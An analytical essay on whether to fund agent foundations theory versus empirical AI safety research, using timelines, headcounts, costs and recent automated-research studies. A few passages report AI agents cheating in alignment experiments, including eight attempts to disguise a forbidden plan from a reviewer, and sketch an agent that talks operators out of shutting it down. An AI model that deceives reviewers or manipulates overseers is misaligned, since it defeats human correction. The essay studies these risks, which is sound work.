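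It would be much harder to persuade a company to use a theory that set it back by a year. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic has started an experiment in which it waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for research into more capable ones. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days for everyone, and UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the difference to competition and investors' demands. The delay a company accepts alone is therefore a poor guide to the delay it would accept if its rivals had to wait too.

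Several proposals would impose such limits on everyone. After the Hugging Face break-in, prominent safety experts signed a public letter calling for countries to coordinate the pace of development. Amodei wants regulators to be able to block models that cross capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. The day he published his second essay, OpenAI's leaders proposed shared safety standards and evolving limits on how far AI should surpass people (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). If regulators blocked a model and only theory could show that it was safe, its developer would have a strong reason to adopt the theory. None of these proposals is binding yet, and regulators might accept ordinary test results instead of theory.

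The length of a delay also affects whether research can expand in time. Suppose the danger arrives on average 12 months after a warning, with the same chance in each month, and theorists need 36 months to finish their work. The chance that they finish first is e^(−36/12), or about 5%. If developers delay the danger by d months, the chance rises to e^(−(36 − d)/12).

| Delay | Chance that theorists finish in time |
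|---|---|
| None | 5.0% |
| Six weeks | 5.6% |
| One year | 14% |
| Two years | 37% |

The pauses of 2026 would hardly have helped a three-year research programme, but the "extra year or two" that Amodei hopes to gain would help a great deal if funders spent some of that time on theory.

### Should theory wait until there is more time?

Kidd replied to James that takeoff speed mattered less to his decision than other questions, such as how soon general AI will arrive. He wasn't sure what research would be most effective if takeoff is fast. He thought agent foundations would be most useful in an AI winter, a long stall in progress that would leave time for highly reliable agent design, or during a moratorium on superintelligence, when AI systems working on alignment could build on existing theory.

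James agreed that theory is more useful in these situations, but he argued that people should hold off on research that takes a long time to produce useful results while the decisive period still looks close. If a moratorium suddenly gives them much more time, they can start that research then.

His argument holds for a large ten-year programme, which will probably finish too late if developers are a few years from building the decisive systems. It is weaker for a small core group, because waiting to fund one could mean starting the moratorium with nobody who knows the field.

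Suppose theorists would need eight years to develop the theory from nothing, or five with a core group already in place. The group would then decide whether they finish in time only if a moratorium lasted at least five years but less than eight, because they would fail in a shorter one and succeed in a longer one regardless. A funder who puts the chance of a moratorium at 10%, and the chance that it would fall in that range at 25%, should put the chance that the group is decisive at 2.5%. The group could still be useful in a longer moratorium by ending it sooner.

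An AI winter is harder to wait for, because funders might need several years to tell whether a slow year was the start of a long stall or an ordinary gap between advances. By then they would have lost much of the extra time from the winter. This is a reason to keep a few theorists at work throughout, though rapid progress in 2026 makes a winter look less likely than it did when Kidd wrote.

A moratorium doesn't look close either. Amodei considers stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, and he distinguishes pacing from halting. Political pressure could change that, particularly after a worse incident. James found the moratorium the more persuasive of Kidd's two cases, mainly because people who already understood agent foundations would be better able to check theory written by AI.

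## Theory as a starting point for AI researchers

A theory may be useful even if theorists don't finish it themselves. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025), a short online essay, starts from the prospect of automated alignment research, in which AI systems do most of the work under human direction. If such systems arrive soon, they could take over research that would take people decades. But someone would have to decide what they work on, and an unfinished theory could help with that decision.

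People can direct an AI better when they understand the subject. Someone who knows no decision theory can only ask an AI to solve alignment and rely on its judgement about what that involves. If theorists have stated the problems and worked out why the obvious answers fail, people can ask for a particular next step and have some basis for judging the reply. The essay therefore calls for as much partial progress as possible in the years or months before AI takes over the research. The argument applies especially to agent foundations, because interpretability is more likely to have practical uses soon anyway.

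If this is right, James was too quick to advise against slow research while the decisive period looks close, and funders should change what they ask for. A group writing for future AI should leave behind clear problem statements, a record of failed approaches, and tests that a good answer would have to pass. One reader of the essay thought the most important products were a framework for verifying an approach, so that people can hand it over, and information about whether the approach will ultimately work.

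### If AI will soon do theory cheaply

The same forecast can support the opposite conclusion. Suppose theorists need three years to reach a result that AI will later be able to reach in a month. If they start three years before that AI arrives, the field gets the result only a month earlier than it would have without them. Another reader compared theory to research on ageing, which AI is also supposed to take over. Ageing researchers can defend their work in a way that theorists can't, because much of it consists of collecting data on very slow processes, and no AI can go back and collect data from twenty years ago.

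Agent foundations researchers can still argue that they help choose problems and check answers. If their groundwork raised the chance that AI works on the right problem from 20% to 30%, that gain would be worth having however fast the AI is, because speed doesn't help an AI that is solving the wrong problem. A funder who expects cheap AI theorists should therefore pay less for proofs and more for well-chosen questions.

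One critic accepted that a half-finished paper on decision theory is probably better than nothing, but thought that short timelines make such research about a tenth as useful. It also takes time away from work on existing models and governance. The critic didn't explain how they arrived at the tenfold reduction. In the logarithmic share model, making theory a tenth as productive would reduce its best allocation from 59 people in a field of a thousand to about six, which may be too few to keep the subject going. The critic also suspected motivated reasoning, since theorists have an interest in an argument that keeps their work relevant. That's a good reason to look for evidence, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

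A mistaken framework could also do harm if AI researchers inherit it. Suppose an AI that chooses its own direction has a 25% chance of success. With a correct framework from human theorists it has a 50% chance, and with a mistaken one it has 10%. If r is the probability that the framework is correct, providing it helps only when

0.5r + 0.1(1 − r) > 0.25,

so r has to be above 37.5%. Few people outside agent foundations are that confident in it. But if the AI notices a mistaken framework half the time and goes back to choosing for itself, the required confidence falls to about 23%. A theory is a safer starting point if its authors explain what would show that it is wrong.

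### Who would put AI to work on theory?

A good starting point helps only if someone gives it to a capable AI. One commenter thought a company's AI workforce would be unlikely to pursue research that the company's leaders didn't respect. Theorists should therefore build their credibility and develop a widely accepted account of how their research would reduce risk.

Another commenter replied that the leaders would hardly matter, because no company stays far ahead for long. As long as one of the leaders sells access to its best models, outsiders can use those models for whatever they like. Critics answered that once AI can do research, companies may use most of their computing power for their own projects, and outsiders will fall behind. The commenter doubted that all companies would do this, or that computing power would limit alignment research much.

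Another worry was that companies might stop selling their best models altogether, for example because the models had become too useful for hacking. If progress also sped up, a 90-day delay could leave outsiders with far weaker systems.

Events in 2026 support both sides. In October OpenAI published hundreds of mathematical results from an internal model. Its report, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, puts the average computing used per result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro use. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly converts this to a cost of between $100 and $1,000. A small theory group could afford that, but it could not have used the model because OpenAI had not released it. Unless AI companies take up agent foundations themselves, outside researchers' access to such models matters a good deal.

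### What AI proved in 2026

OpenAI's October release contained 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 it had given the model. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI claims to have solved 63% of the 372 completely and special cases of another 27%. If so, the model fully solved about 6% of the problems it tried. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each of the 372 results cost between about $1,100 and $11,000, including the money spent on failed attempts. A few of the most impressive results took a different procedure and probably cost much more.

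Some of the proofs come with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step. Leech and colleagues report complete Lean proofs for 42% of the problems, while Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026) counts Lean proofs for 162 of the 722 manuscripts, or 22%. These percentages aren't directly comparable because one problem can have several manuscripts. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and affected the other two, and that it revised 14 more.

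These results make it hard to argue that AI can't do serious theory. One paper proves that the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Previously, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a narrowing sliver of that region. The proof has a Lean version, and someone outside OpenAI has replicated the Lean check.

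But in each case the model started with a problem that somebody had already stated. Anthropic (2026), commenting on First Proof, a test of AI on research mathematics, agreed with the test's creators that most modern research consists of working out what the question is. Agent foundations is an extreme case, because theorists are still looking for the right definitions of an agent, a goal and corrigibility.

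Suppose a theorist defines a corrigible agent as one that never stops its operators from pressing the off switch. An AI could design an agent and prove that it satisfies this definition, and a computer could confirm the proof. The agent might still talk its operators out of wanting to press the switch, because the definition wrongly allows it.

Quick proofs from AI can still help theorists find good definitions. An AI might prove that a manipulative agent satisfies the definition above, and a theorist would then discard that definition. About a fifth of OpenAI's 372 results are counterexamples, so the model can evidently find them. Theorists could also ask whether two definitions are equivalent. Mathematicians came to trust Alan Turing's definition of computation partly because it agreed with one that Alonzo Church had reached in a very different way. If an AI can settle such questions in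 hours, a theorist can try many more definitions in a year. The theorist would still have to recognise that manipulation is unacceptable, because nothing in the original definition rules it out.

### Two attempts at open-ended research

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested AI agents on questions whose answers cannot be scored automatically. They took the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not look up the answers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to design a detector that warns when the data given to a certain kind of model no longer resemble the data it was built for. The papers' authors graded the results.

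Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, and extra computing power for experiments. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments with almost no help. Their first hypotheses were close to the ones the human authors had started with. But the authors scored the finished papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

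The main problem was the agents' judgement. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few unsuccessful signals from inside the model and concluded that no such signal could work, which its reviewer called a "proof by example" fallacy. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. They also asked other AI systems to review their drafts. These systems found many of the faults that the human experts later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims.

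This is discouraging for anyone who expects AI to choose good definitions unaided, because a theorist also has to notice when an approach isn't working and start again. It suggests that human direction was still valuable in mid-2026. But Kirgis and colleagues studied only two questions. The graders also knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approaches. A repeat of one task with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures, but both companies have since released stronger models.

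Neither question came from agent foundations. An agent working on machine learning can run another experiment when its argument looks weak. An agent trying to define what a goal is often has no experiment to run, so its judgement could matter even more.

### A direct test of human starting points

AI did much better when it had a score to improve. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten known failures, including deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each one, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train the failure out of a small model. Each agent proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour and saw the score, repeating this cycle for up to 48 hours.

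Each failure had three to five benchmarks that the agents tried to improve. On each benchmark, the score was the fraction of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

closed = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline).

A method that raised a result from 60% to 80%, where 100% is perfect, would therefore score 0.5. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmark scores with a geometric mean, which falls to zero if any score is zero, so an agent couldn't succeed by improving only the easiest benchmark. They also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities and hid one more benchmark from the agents.

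The agents' best methods improved scores on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures, and the gains carried over to larger models. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers also proposed methods for seven of the failures, and the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers had at most eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison.

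They also tested something close to the claim that human ideas give AI a better start. They gave each of 30 new runs one human idea to try first, and let the agents in another 30 choose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well, which suggests that starting from a human idea neither helped nor did lasting harm.

The result is weaker evidence against funding theory than it looks. A researcher had spent at most a day on each idea, while theorists have worked on some problems in agent foundations for over a decade. The agents could also abandon a bad idea as soon as another one scored higher, which theorists usually can't do. Every run began with a review of the existing literature, so even the agents that chose their own direction built on human research.

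That literature seems to have mattered a lot. When Chen and colleagues removed the review from a run on flattery, the share of possible improvement that the agents achieved fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. They tried this only once, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Of all the methods that agents proposed for flattery, 98% followed one approach built on a published technique. Existing research can evidently direct AI researchers, as the essay expects, but it can also narrow what they try. This can help or hinder them, depending on the problem. When Chen and colleagues accepted only novel methods, the winning method did much better than the usual one in a behavioural audit on power seeking and worse on flattery.

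### Does automation favour work that a computer can score?

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute distinguish crisp tasks from fuzzy ones in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026). A crisp task, such as proving a stated theorem, has clear criteria for success, while a fuzzy task lacks them and reasonable experts may disagree about whether somebody has done it well. Fuzzy tasks include deciding what an experiment implies about a future AI and whether a definition captures what people mean by deception.

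Evidence from 2026 suggests that automation favours crisp work, at least for now. OpenAI's model had stated problems and Chen and colleagues' agents had benchmarks, while Kirgis and colleagues' agents had neither and failed. The last part of this comparison rests on only two papers, so it would be unwise to assume that the difference will persist.

Uneven automation of research could affect how funders divide their budgets. Suppose an experimenter spends 80% of the week writing code and running tests, while a theorist spends 30% of it on proofs. If AI took over those tasks entirely, the experimenter could get five times as much done and the theorist only about 1.4 times as much. This seems to favor hiring experimenters, unless agents can do the work that can be scored with little supervision. In that case, another experimenter may add less than someone who works out what the agents should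 be trying to achieve.

Chen and colleagues suggest a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, AI searches for methods, and people refine the promising ones. Theory could help with the first step when nobody knows what to measure. It isn't needed for many failures, since empirical researchers built benchmarks for deception and flattery without a theory of agency. The case for agent foundations is stronger for failures that have no benchmark because they have never appeared, but Chen and colleagues propose another way to anticipate these, which is to train a model to predict new failures from those of earlier generations.

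The bias towards crisp work also affects whether safety research keeps up with capability research. Bowkis and colleagues argue that fuzzy tasks are especially common in alignment, because nobody can safely deploy a dangerous AI to test how it behaves. A company can usually measure capability quickly and try again. Chen and colleagues likewise expect that some alignment failures will appear only after an agent has worked for days, so automated alignment research could fall behind capability research even as both speed up. A funder who finds this likely should be less confident in trial and error, but that doesn't imply that AI will be any better at producing the missing theory.

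### Checking theory that people did not write

Checking the logic of a proof is becoming much faster. In September Anthropic used a swarm of agents to produce a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and by November its researchers could do the same in 30 hours, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. The startup Axiom Math formalised a proof tens of thousands of pages long and reported finding 96 minor errors in 47 published papers along the way.

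A valid formal proof can still prove something other than what its readers think. Days after OpenAI's October release, Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had confirmed the formal statements matched the original problems. A separate study found that the Lean proof for OpenAI's earlier solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion, doesn't correspond to the accompanying paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Anders Hansen, who led the study, thinks the Lean version probably does describe a solution. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

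People can sometimes catch a mismatch by reading the formal statement alone. The statement of the zeta function result is nine lines long and uses a definition from a shared library that mathematicians already rely on. No comparable library contains an accepted definition of a goal or of corrigibility, so a formal theorem about safe agents could depend on many new definitions, any of which might have a loophole. Human theorists could start building such a library now, and future AI could use it even if nobody had proved anything important with it.

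They would also need AI to write intelligibly. ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that one senior mathematician tried to read OpenAI's paper on one of his favourite problems and said that, as a journal editor, he would have put it straight in the bin. A mathematician who only wants to know whether a theorem is true can rely on the computer's check, but a safety researcher has to understand why the theorem should apply to a real system, which no proof checker can settle.

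Some critics of the essay thought the plan would fail at this point because the AI doing the research would be misaligned. Formal proof reduces the problem, since an untrustworthy author can't make an invalid argument pass the check. But that author could still choose a misleading definition or prove a weaker theorem than the one requested. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these cases, the agent resubmitted the same method hoping for a luckier score, but in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from a reviewer. These agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection, and a theory has no hidden benchmark that could expose a false success.

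Bowkis and colleagues argue that an AI can mislead people without bad intentions. Developers train it partly on human approval, which removes the mistakes that people notice and leaves the ones they don't. Its mistakes may also differ from human ones. For example, it might name a file "scheming_test.py", letting the model being tested recognize the test.

The errors may also be correlated. Suppose five studies support the claim that a system is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all five are wrong is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. If there is a 5% chance that all five depend on the same bad assumption, the risk is more than 150 times higher. In AI-written theory, that assumption could be a mistaken definition of agency, and even a large number of correct theorems based on it would add almost nothing to the case for safety.

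People who already understand agent foundations would probably be better at checking such work, as James thought. But Bowkis and colleagues point out that experts can all be wrong together, as nineteenth-century physicists were about the ether that supposedly carried light. An AI that starts from the theorists' framework could repeat their mistakes, and the theorists would be poorly placed to notice. A funder who pays for theory as a starting point for AI should therefore also pay some reviewers who doubt the framework.

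## What theory costs in people, money and time

Those reviewers would come from the same small pool of people as the theorists. Agent foundations research is cheap in money, as its defenders often say, because a theorist needs a salary and very little computing power. The main sacrifice is the other work its researchers could have done. That loss may be close to nothing for a logician who would otherwise leave AI safety, but it is very large for somebody who would otherwise lead a good team of experimenters.

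### How many people do this work

Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, published in September 2025, estimates that technical AI safety had 604 full-time equivalents, about twice as many as in 2022. Another 500 or so people worked on policy, governance and advocacy. Only three of the 67 active technical organisations are agent foundations groups: Dovetail Research with five people, CORAL with two and Orthogonal with one. Together they make up 1.3% of the technical total. MIRI had ten more people, but McAleese marks its technical research as closed in 2024. The number of people in agent foundations groups therefore fell from 18 to 8 while the rest of the field grew quickly.

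The count is rough. McAleese looked at each organisation's team page, its staff on LinkedIn and its published work, then made what he calls an intuitive guess. One reader noticed that he had also raised his figures for earlier years, and suggested that the true total might be 50% to 100% higher. McAleese replied that he had revised the figures partly because he used a simpler model of how organisations grow.

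His list also leaves out some theorists, such as Wentworth and Demski, though it includes a few other individuals. Both appear in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), which sorts researchers by topic instead of employer. The review gives no headcount for agent foundations, and its compilers spent only about two hours on each entry. It estimates that one to ten people work on each of several related topics, such as how an agent could trust its successors, but some names appear under more than one topic, so adding the estimates would count some people twice. If theory has 30 people and the whole field has 1,000, theory's share is 3%. A reasonable guess is between 1% and 3%.

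That share has probably fallen since. At the 21% annual growth that McAleese estimated, the technical field would have had about 730 people by September 2026, and Anthropic has since begun moving capabilities staff into safety work. No AI company has announced anything similar for agent foundations. Safety researchers of every kind are still scarce. Olson (2026) wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight.

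### The price of a theorist

Theory costs little money, though the exact amount is uncertain. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, estimates that philanthropic funding for AI safety was $110 million to $130 million in 2024. Dividing that by the 1,100 people in McAleese's technical and non-technical counts gives $100,000 to $118,000 each. Philanthropists probably spend more than that on each researcher they support, because AI companies and governments pay for their own safety staff. If a theorist costs $150,000 a year, ten cost $1.5 million, or a little over 1% of the philanthropic total. Training adds a one-off cost of $5,000 to $40,000 for each person who moves into the field, according to the same site.

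Suppose an experimenter earns the same salary as a theorist but also needs $50,000 of computing power a year. A funder could then pay four theorists for the price of three experimenters. This saving would justify choosing theory only if the two kinds of work were already close in value. Theorists may also start spending more on computing if they pay for AI to produce proofs.

### Whose skills transfer?

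MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors, has asked people across the field what kinds of people they need. *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024), by yams, Jones and colleagues, draws on 31 interviews to describe three types. Connectors link theory to experiments, and use an original view of the problem to choose which experiments to run. Iterators run experiments quickly and learn from each result. Amplifiers manage people and projects.

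Safety teams at AI companies mostly wanted iterators, since they had more ideas for experiments than staff to run them. Most small organisations existed to pursue one founder's ideas and didn't need a second person with a vision, so they also preferred iterators. In the discussion below the report, yams said interviewees had asked for things like 50 more iterators, 10 amplifiers to manage them and one or two connectors.

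One reader replied that asking existing organisations how many connectors they need is like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. The objection is fair, because hiring plans show how many people current research programmes can take on but give little evidence about whether the field needs a new programme.

Many agent foundations researchers aren't connectors in this sense, because most connectors can design and run experiments themselves. yams and colleagues thought there were few opportunities for people pursuing theory unrelated to current AI systems. If a theorist can't do experiments well and no employer wants more theory, the realistic alternative is often a job outside AI safety, so funding them takes little away from experimental safety work. Funding a university mathematician who would never otherwise have joined the field doesn't take anything away from it either.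 Motivation can matter as much as skill, since someone bored by experiments may do them badly or soon quit.

A funder shouldn't just take a theorist's word for this, though, because people who prefer theory have an obvious reason to think they would be useless at anything else. AI can also now write much of the code for an experiment, which makes empirical work more accessible to mathematicians, although perhaps by less than it seems. John Teichman of MATS, who interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, heard that senior engineers get far more out of AI coding tools than junior ones. Beginners often accept bad designs from the AI that experienced engineers would notice.

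At the other extreme are people who can link theory to experiments. In the same discussion, yams claimed that five iterators, one amplifier and one connector achieve more together than 30 iterators. Taken literally, the amplifier and the connector are together worth at least 25 iterators. Yams was arguing for balanced teams, not reporting a measurement, but even if the two were worth only five iterators, moving the connector into pure theory would substantially reduce what the team achieves.

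Teichman's interviewees still preferred iterators, but a majority of the technical organisations expected connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the routine work of running experiments. Defenders of theory might welcome this forecast, because it suggests that the field will need more people who can ask new questions. But those people could also direct large amounts of automated experimental work, so the field would give up more by using them as theorists. The forecast could easily be wrong. Teichman told a reader who asked that MATS hadn't formally checked how well the 2024 report had held up.

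### The scarcity of mentors

Teichman found that technical organisations were short of senior people who could supervise others, even when they had money to hire. Each senior researcher can supervise only a limited number of juniors well. Employers therefore looked for people who could already work independently and turned away promising candidates they had no time to train.

Training inexperienced theorists takes up senior researchers' time, even if funding them takes few experimenters away from their work. In the view of yams and colleagues, the field was attracting too many inexperienced connectors, who had little chance of being useful straight away. Connectors take a long time to develop, and they train largely by talking with experienced researchers, who are very busy. If a senior researcher could supervise either three new theorists or three new experimenters, choosing the theorists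 would leave the field with three fewer trained experimenters, even if none of the theorists would ever have run an experiment.

Less is given up if the supervisor is also a committed theorist with no interest in supervising anything else. But the whole subject has perhaps 30 people, some of them beginners, so there can't be many such supervisors.

### When is research on a risk worth most?

The value of research also depends on when people do it. In *The Timing of Labour Aimed at Reducing Existential Risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord asked which work on a distant danger to do early and which to leave until later. His main reason for waiting is what he calls nearsightedness. People see a danger more clearly as it gets closer, so researchers who start early may choose the wrong problem or the wrong approach. Somebody else might have solved the problem anyway, or later tools might have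 made it much easier. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done then was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

Ord also gave several reasons to start early. A field heading in the wrong direction gains more the sooner it changes course. Skills are useful for longer if people learn them early, and an hour spent recruiting might produce a hundred hours of work later. Some research also has many stages that must happen in order, like building the storeys of a skyscraper. Ord called this serial depth and was least sure about it as a reason to start early. He noted that examples from business suggest starting a couple of years ahead at most.

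Agent foundations has some of the features that favour an early start. Theorists may need a good definition before they can prove anything useful, and others may need the proof before they can design a system around it. If current methods could never produce a safe superintelligence, researchers would want to know as soon as possible, though showing this would change the field's course only if people believed the result and acted on it. Nearsightedness also applies to theory, since a theorist may spend years on an idealised agent that turns out to resemble no real AI, or on proofs that AI could soon produce in days.

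When Ord wrote, surveys of experts put the median date for roughly human-level AI at 2040 or 2050, so he could recommend leaving most of the specific research for later decades. Much less time now remains for that later research. In *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), Ord gave a median date of 2038 for AI that transforms the world, with an 80% range of 3 to 100 years. He lists foundational research among the kinds of work that produce benefits only after several years, and thinks people working on AI are probably underrating such projects.

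Ord discounts slow projects by the chance that transformative AI arrives first. He sees about a 1 in 5 chance of that within five years, so a project that takes five years to produce results keeps 80% of its value and has to be 1.25 times as good as one that produces them immediately. Kokotajlo's median date for AI that matches top experts at virtually every cognitive task is 2030. For someone who accepts that date and thinks theory has to be ready before such AI arrives, a five-year project started in 2026 keeps less than half its value and has to be more than twice as good. Ord wrote before AI progress sped up in the summer of 2026, so his discount may now be too small.

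In a postscript to the 2014 essay, Ord added an argument from Owen Cotton-Barratt for doing specific research early. If a danger arrives soon, fewer people will have worked on it, so each extra researcher matters more. A field of 600 people growing by 21% a year does about 1,300 person-years of work over two years and 10,300 over eight. If doubling the total halves the value of an extra person-year, a person-year of work done now is worth nearly eight times as much if the danger arrives in two years as if it arrives in eight. This is a good reason to hedge against an early danger, but it favours work that is useful quickly, because theory that takes eight years to mature would come too late in the cases where extra work matters most.

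### What gradual takeoff changes about work done now

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research argued in *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work* (2022) that how safety researchers should see their job depends on the speed of takeoff. In a fast takeoff, the danger never looks much more obvious than it does today, so people who already worry about it will do most of the alignment research. They should pick an unsolved technical problem and try to solve it. In a slow takeoff, many alignment problems appear first in weaker systems, and companies will assign many people to them for commercial reasons. Safety researchers should then try to predict which parts of the problem those people will neglect.

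His example was using AI systems to help people evaluate other AI systems. Researchers had proposed elaborate versions of this idea, but he came to think companies would obviously do the simple versions anyway. OpenAI's automated monitors suggest he was right. On this view, the early proposals were mainly useful as predictions of how far such methods could go.

The value a researcher adds depends on replaceability, or how likely it is that others would do or fund the work anyway. Companies show little sign of doing agent foundations research themselves, which gives theory a better defence under gradual takeoff than its supporters usually offer. Suppose companies would eventually do 70% of what an independent empirical researcher does, and 10% of what a theorist does. The empirical researcher then adds 30% of the apparent value of their work, and the theorist adds 90%. The theorist's work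 could therefore have a third of the apparent value of the empirical researcher's and still add as much.

But companies also neglect ideas that don't work. A funder has to believe that companies would neglect agent foundations even if it were useful, perhaps because the benefits would come too late or go to everyone. Empirical researchers can also choose experiments that companies have no commercial reason to run. The best alternative to funding a theorist may therefore be funding an experimenter on a neglected problem, whose work is also hard to replace.

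One reply to Shlegeris defended trying to solve technical problems, even for someone certain of a slow takeoff. Nobody knows how long safety research will take, and if it takes a year longer than takeoff, the result comes too late, however slow takeoff is. Most of the effort may come during takeoff, when far more people will be involved, but extra people can't always make up for lost time. The commenter added that even proven ideas need time to spread, since everyone able to build dangerous AI has to understand and apply them. Biologists took decades to accept evolution. Another reader pointed out that bias in machine learning had become a mainstream concern in about five years. The commenter replied that it still had no agreed safe practices like those for building bridges.

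The reply shows that a slow takeoff doesn't by itself justify waiting, but uncertainty about how long the research takes has a limited effect. Suppose theory needs between 1 and 100 years, with every doubling in that range equally likely, and takeoff leaves eight years. Theorists who start now have a 45% chance of finishing in time. If they wait three years, their chance falls to 35%. With 20 years available, the same delay lowers the chance from 65% to about 62%. Waiting always reduces the chance of finishing in this example, but by less when takeoff is slower, and the funder still has to compare that reduction with what the theorists could do in the meantime.

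### Can a handful of theorists achieve anything?

Headcount is a poor guide to what theorists can achieve. In the discussion of his count, McAleese contrasted the Apollo programme, which employed about 400,000 people, with the law of gravitation, which one person worked out. Theory is more like the second case. But people remember Newton because he succeeded, and nobody has a list of the isolated thinkers who spent their lives on theories that failed. Newton could also check his law against the movements of the planets.

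The MATS interviews give some reason to think isolation is harmful. Interviewees repeatedly told yams and colleagues that people develop good conceptual judgement by arguing regularly with a network of well-informed peers, as well as by reading and running experiments. Connectors are also more likely than iterators to stay attached to an early idea. An experimenter working alone still gets results that contradict a bad hunch, but a theorist may need another person to challenge it.

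A group of ten people contains 45 possible pairs, while separate groups of five, two and one contain 11 in total. These numbers exaggerate the difference, since theorists can talk to people at other organisations, and many conversations are useless. A lone theorist probably needs a small community that knows the subject, not necessarily a large employer. Nobody appears to have measured how small that community can be before progress stops.

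When a research group breaks up, its papers remain available, but its supervisors and its unpublished knowledge of which approaches failed, and why, are easier to lose. Suppose each experienced theorist can train one newcomer every two years, and the newcomer can then train others. The number of theorists would double every two years, so eight could become 32 in four years. If half of the eight left first, reaching 32 would take six years. That two-year delay could take up most of the time available after a warning.

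Some of that knowledge stays in use if former members keep working. Demski still works on agent foundations, so the end of MIRI's technical research didn't erase everything its researchers had learned. Breaking up a group can help if its members had been reinforcing one another's mistakes, or if they take useful ideas to empirical teams. A funder who wants to preserve a theory community might therefore get good value from paying for regular meetings and careful records, even if the researchers work at different organisations.

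### Moving ten researchers

If funders persuaded ten empirical researchers to switch to agent foundations for five years, the field would grow from 8 people to 18, on McAleese's count. The rest of technical safety would shrink from 596 to 586, or by 1.7%. These figures don't show whether the ten would achieve more in agent foundations than in empirical work.

Let L be the amount of empirical work the field loses, measured in average researchers, and r the share of it that others would do anyway. Let p be the chance that theory matures in time, and f the fraction of the five years in which the newcomers are productive. The move breaks even if a productive year of theory that matures in time is worth v years of average empirical work, where

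v = L(1 − r) / (10pf).

The table assumes that companies would do 40% of the lost work anyway (r = 0.4), that each newcomer spends the first of the five years learning (f = 0.8), and that empirical work yields benefits immediately. It uses an 80% chance that theory matures in time, as Ord's forecast suggests, and a more pessimistic 50%.

| Who moves | Empirical work lost (L) | Break-even value if p = 80% | Break-even value if p = 50% |
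|---|---|---|---|
| Ten average researchers | 10 | 0.94 | 1.5 |
| Eight average researchers and two connectors, each worth five | 18 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| Ten people half as productive as average at empirical work | 5 | 0.47 | 0.75 |

Including two connectors raises the required value by 80%, so the choice of people matters a lot. Whether theory could reach the required values depends mainly on how quickly returns diminish. With the logarithmic returns and other assumptions of the earlier share model, each of the ten would be worth about 3.0 average empirical researchers, which is enough to meet the requirement in every row. With the gentler curve, each would be worth about 0.64, which is enough only in the last row and only if p is 80%.

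Both figures halve if developers would use the results only half the time. The gentler curve then gives 0.32, which is too low for any row. The logarithmic curve gives 1.5, which justifies moving average researchers but not a group that includes the two connectors. These figures leave out the mentors the researchers would need and any minimum group size, which could make ten people much more useful together than one at a time.

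Recruiting ten mathematicians from outside the field would not take anyone away from empirical research, so L would be zero. They would still need supervision and cost $1.5 million a year. At the costs assumed earlier, that money could instead pay for seven or eight experimenters if the field had enough senior researchers to supervise them, though Teichman's interviews suggest that it often doesn't.

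## How to tell whether theory is making progress

Moving ten researchers into theory is worthwhile only if the theory makes progress, which funders find hard to judge. A funder who can't judge progress doesn't know when to expand or close a group, or whether a small group is worth keeping as an option. Suppose a funder has promised ten theorists ten years of support and thinks it 80% likely that they are on an unproductive path. If the funder could always recognise such a path at a three-year review, ending support then would free 70 person-years in 80% of cases, or 56 on average. A review no better than a coin toss would also free people for other work, but it would close productive groups at the same rate as unproductive ones.

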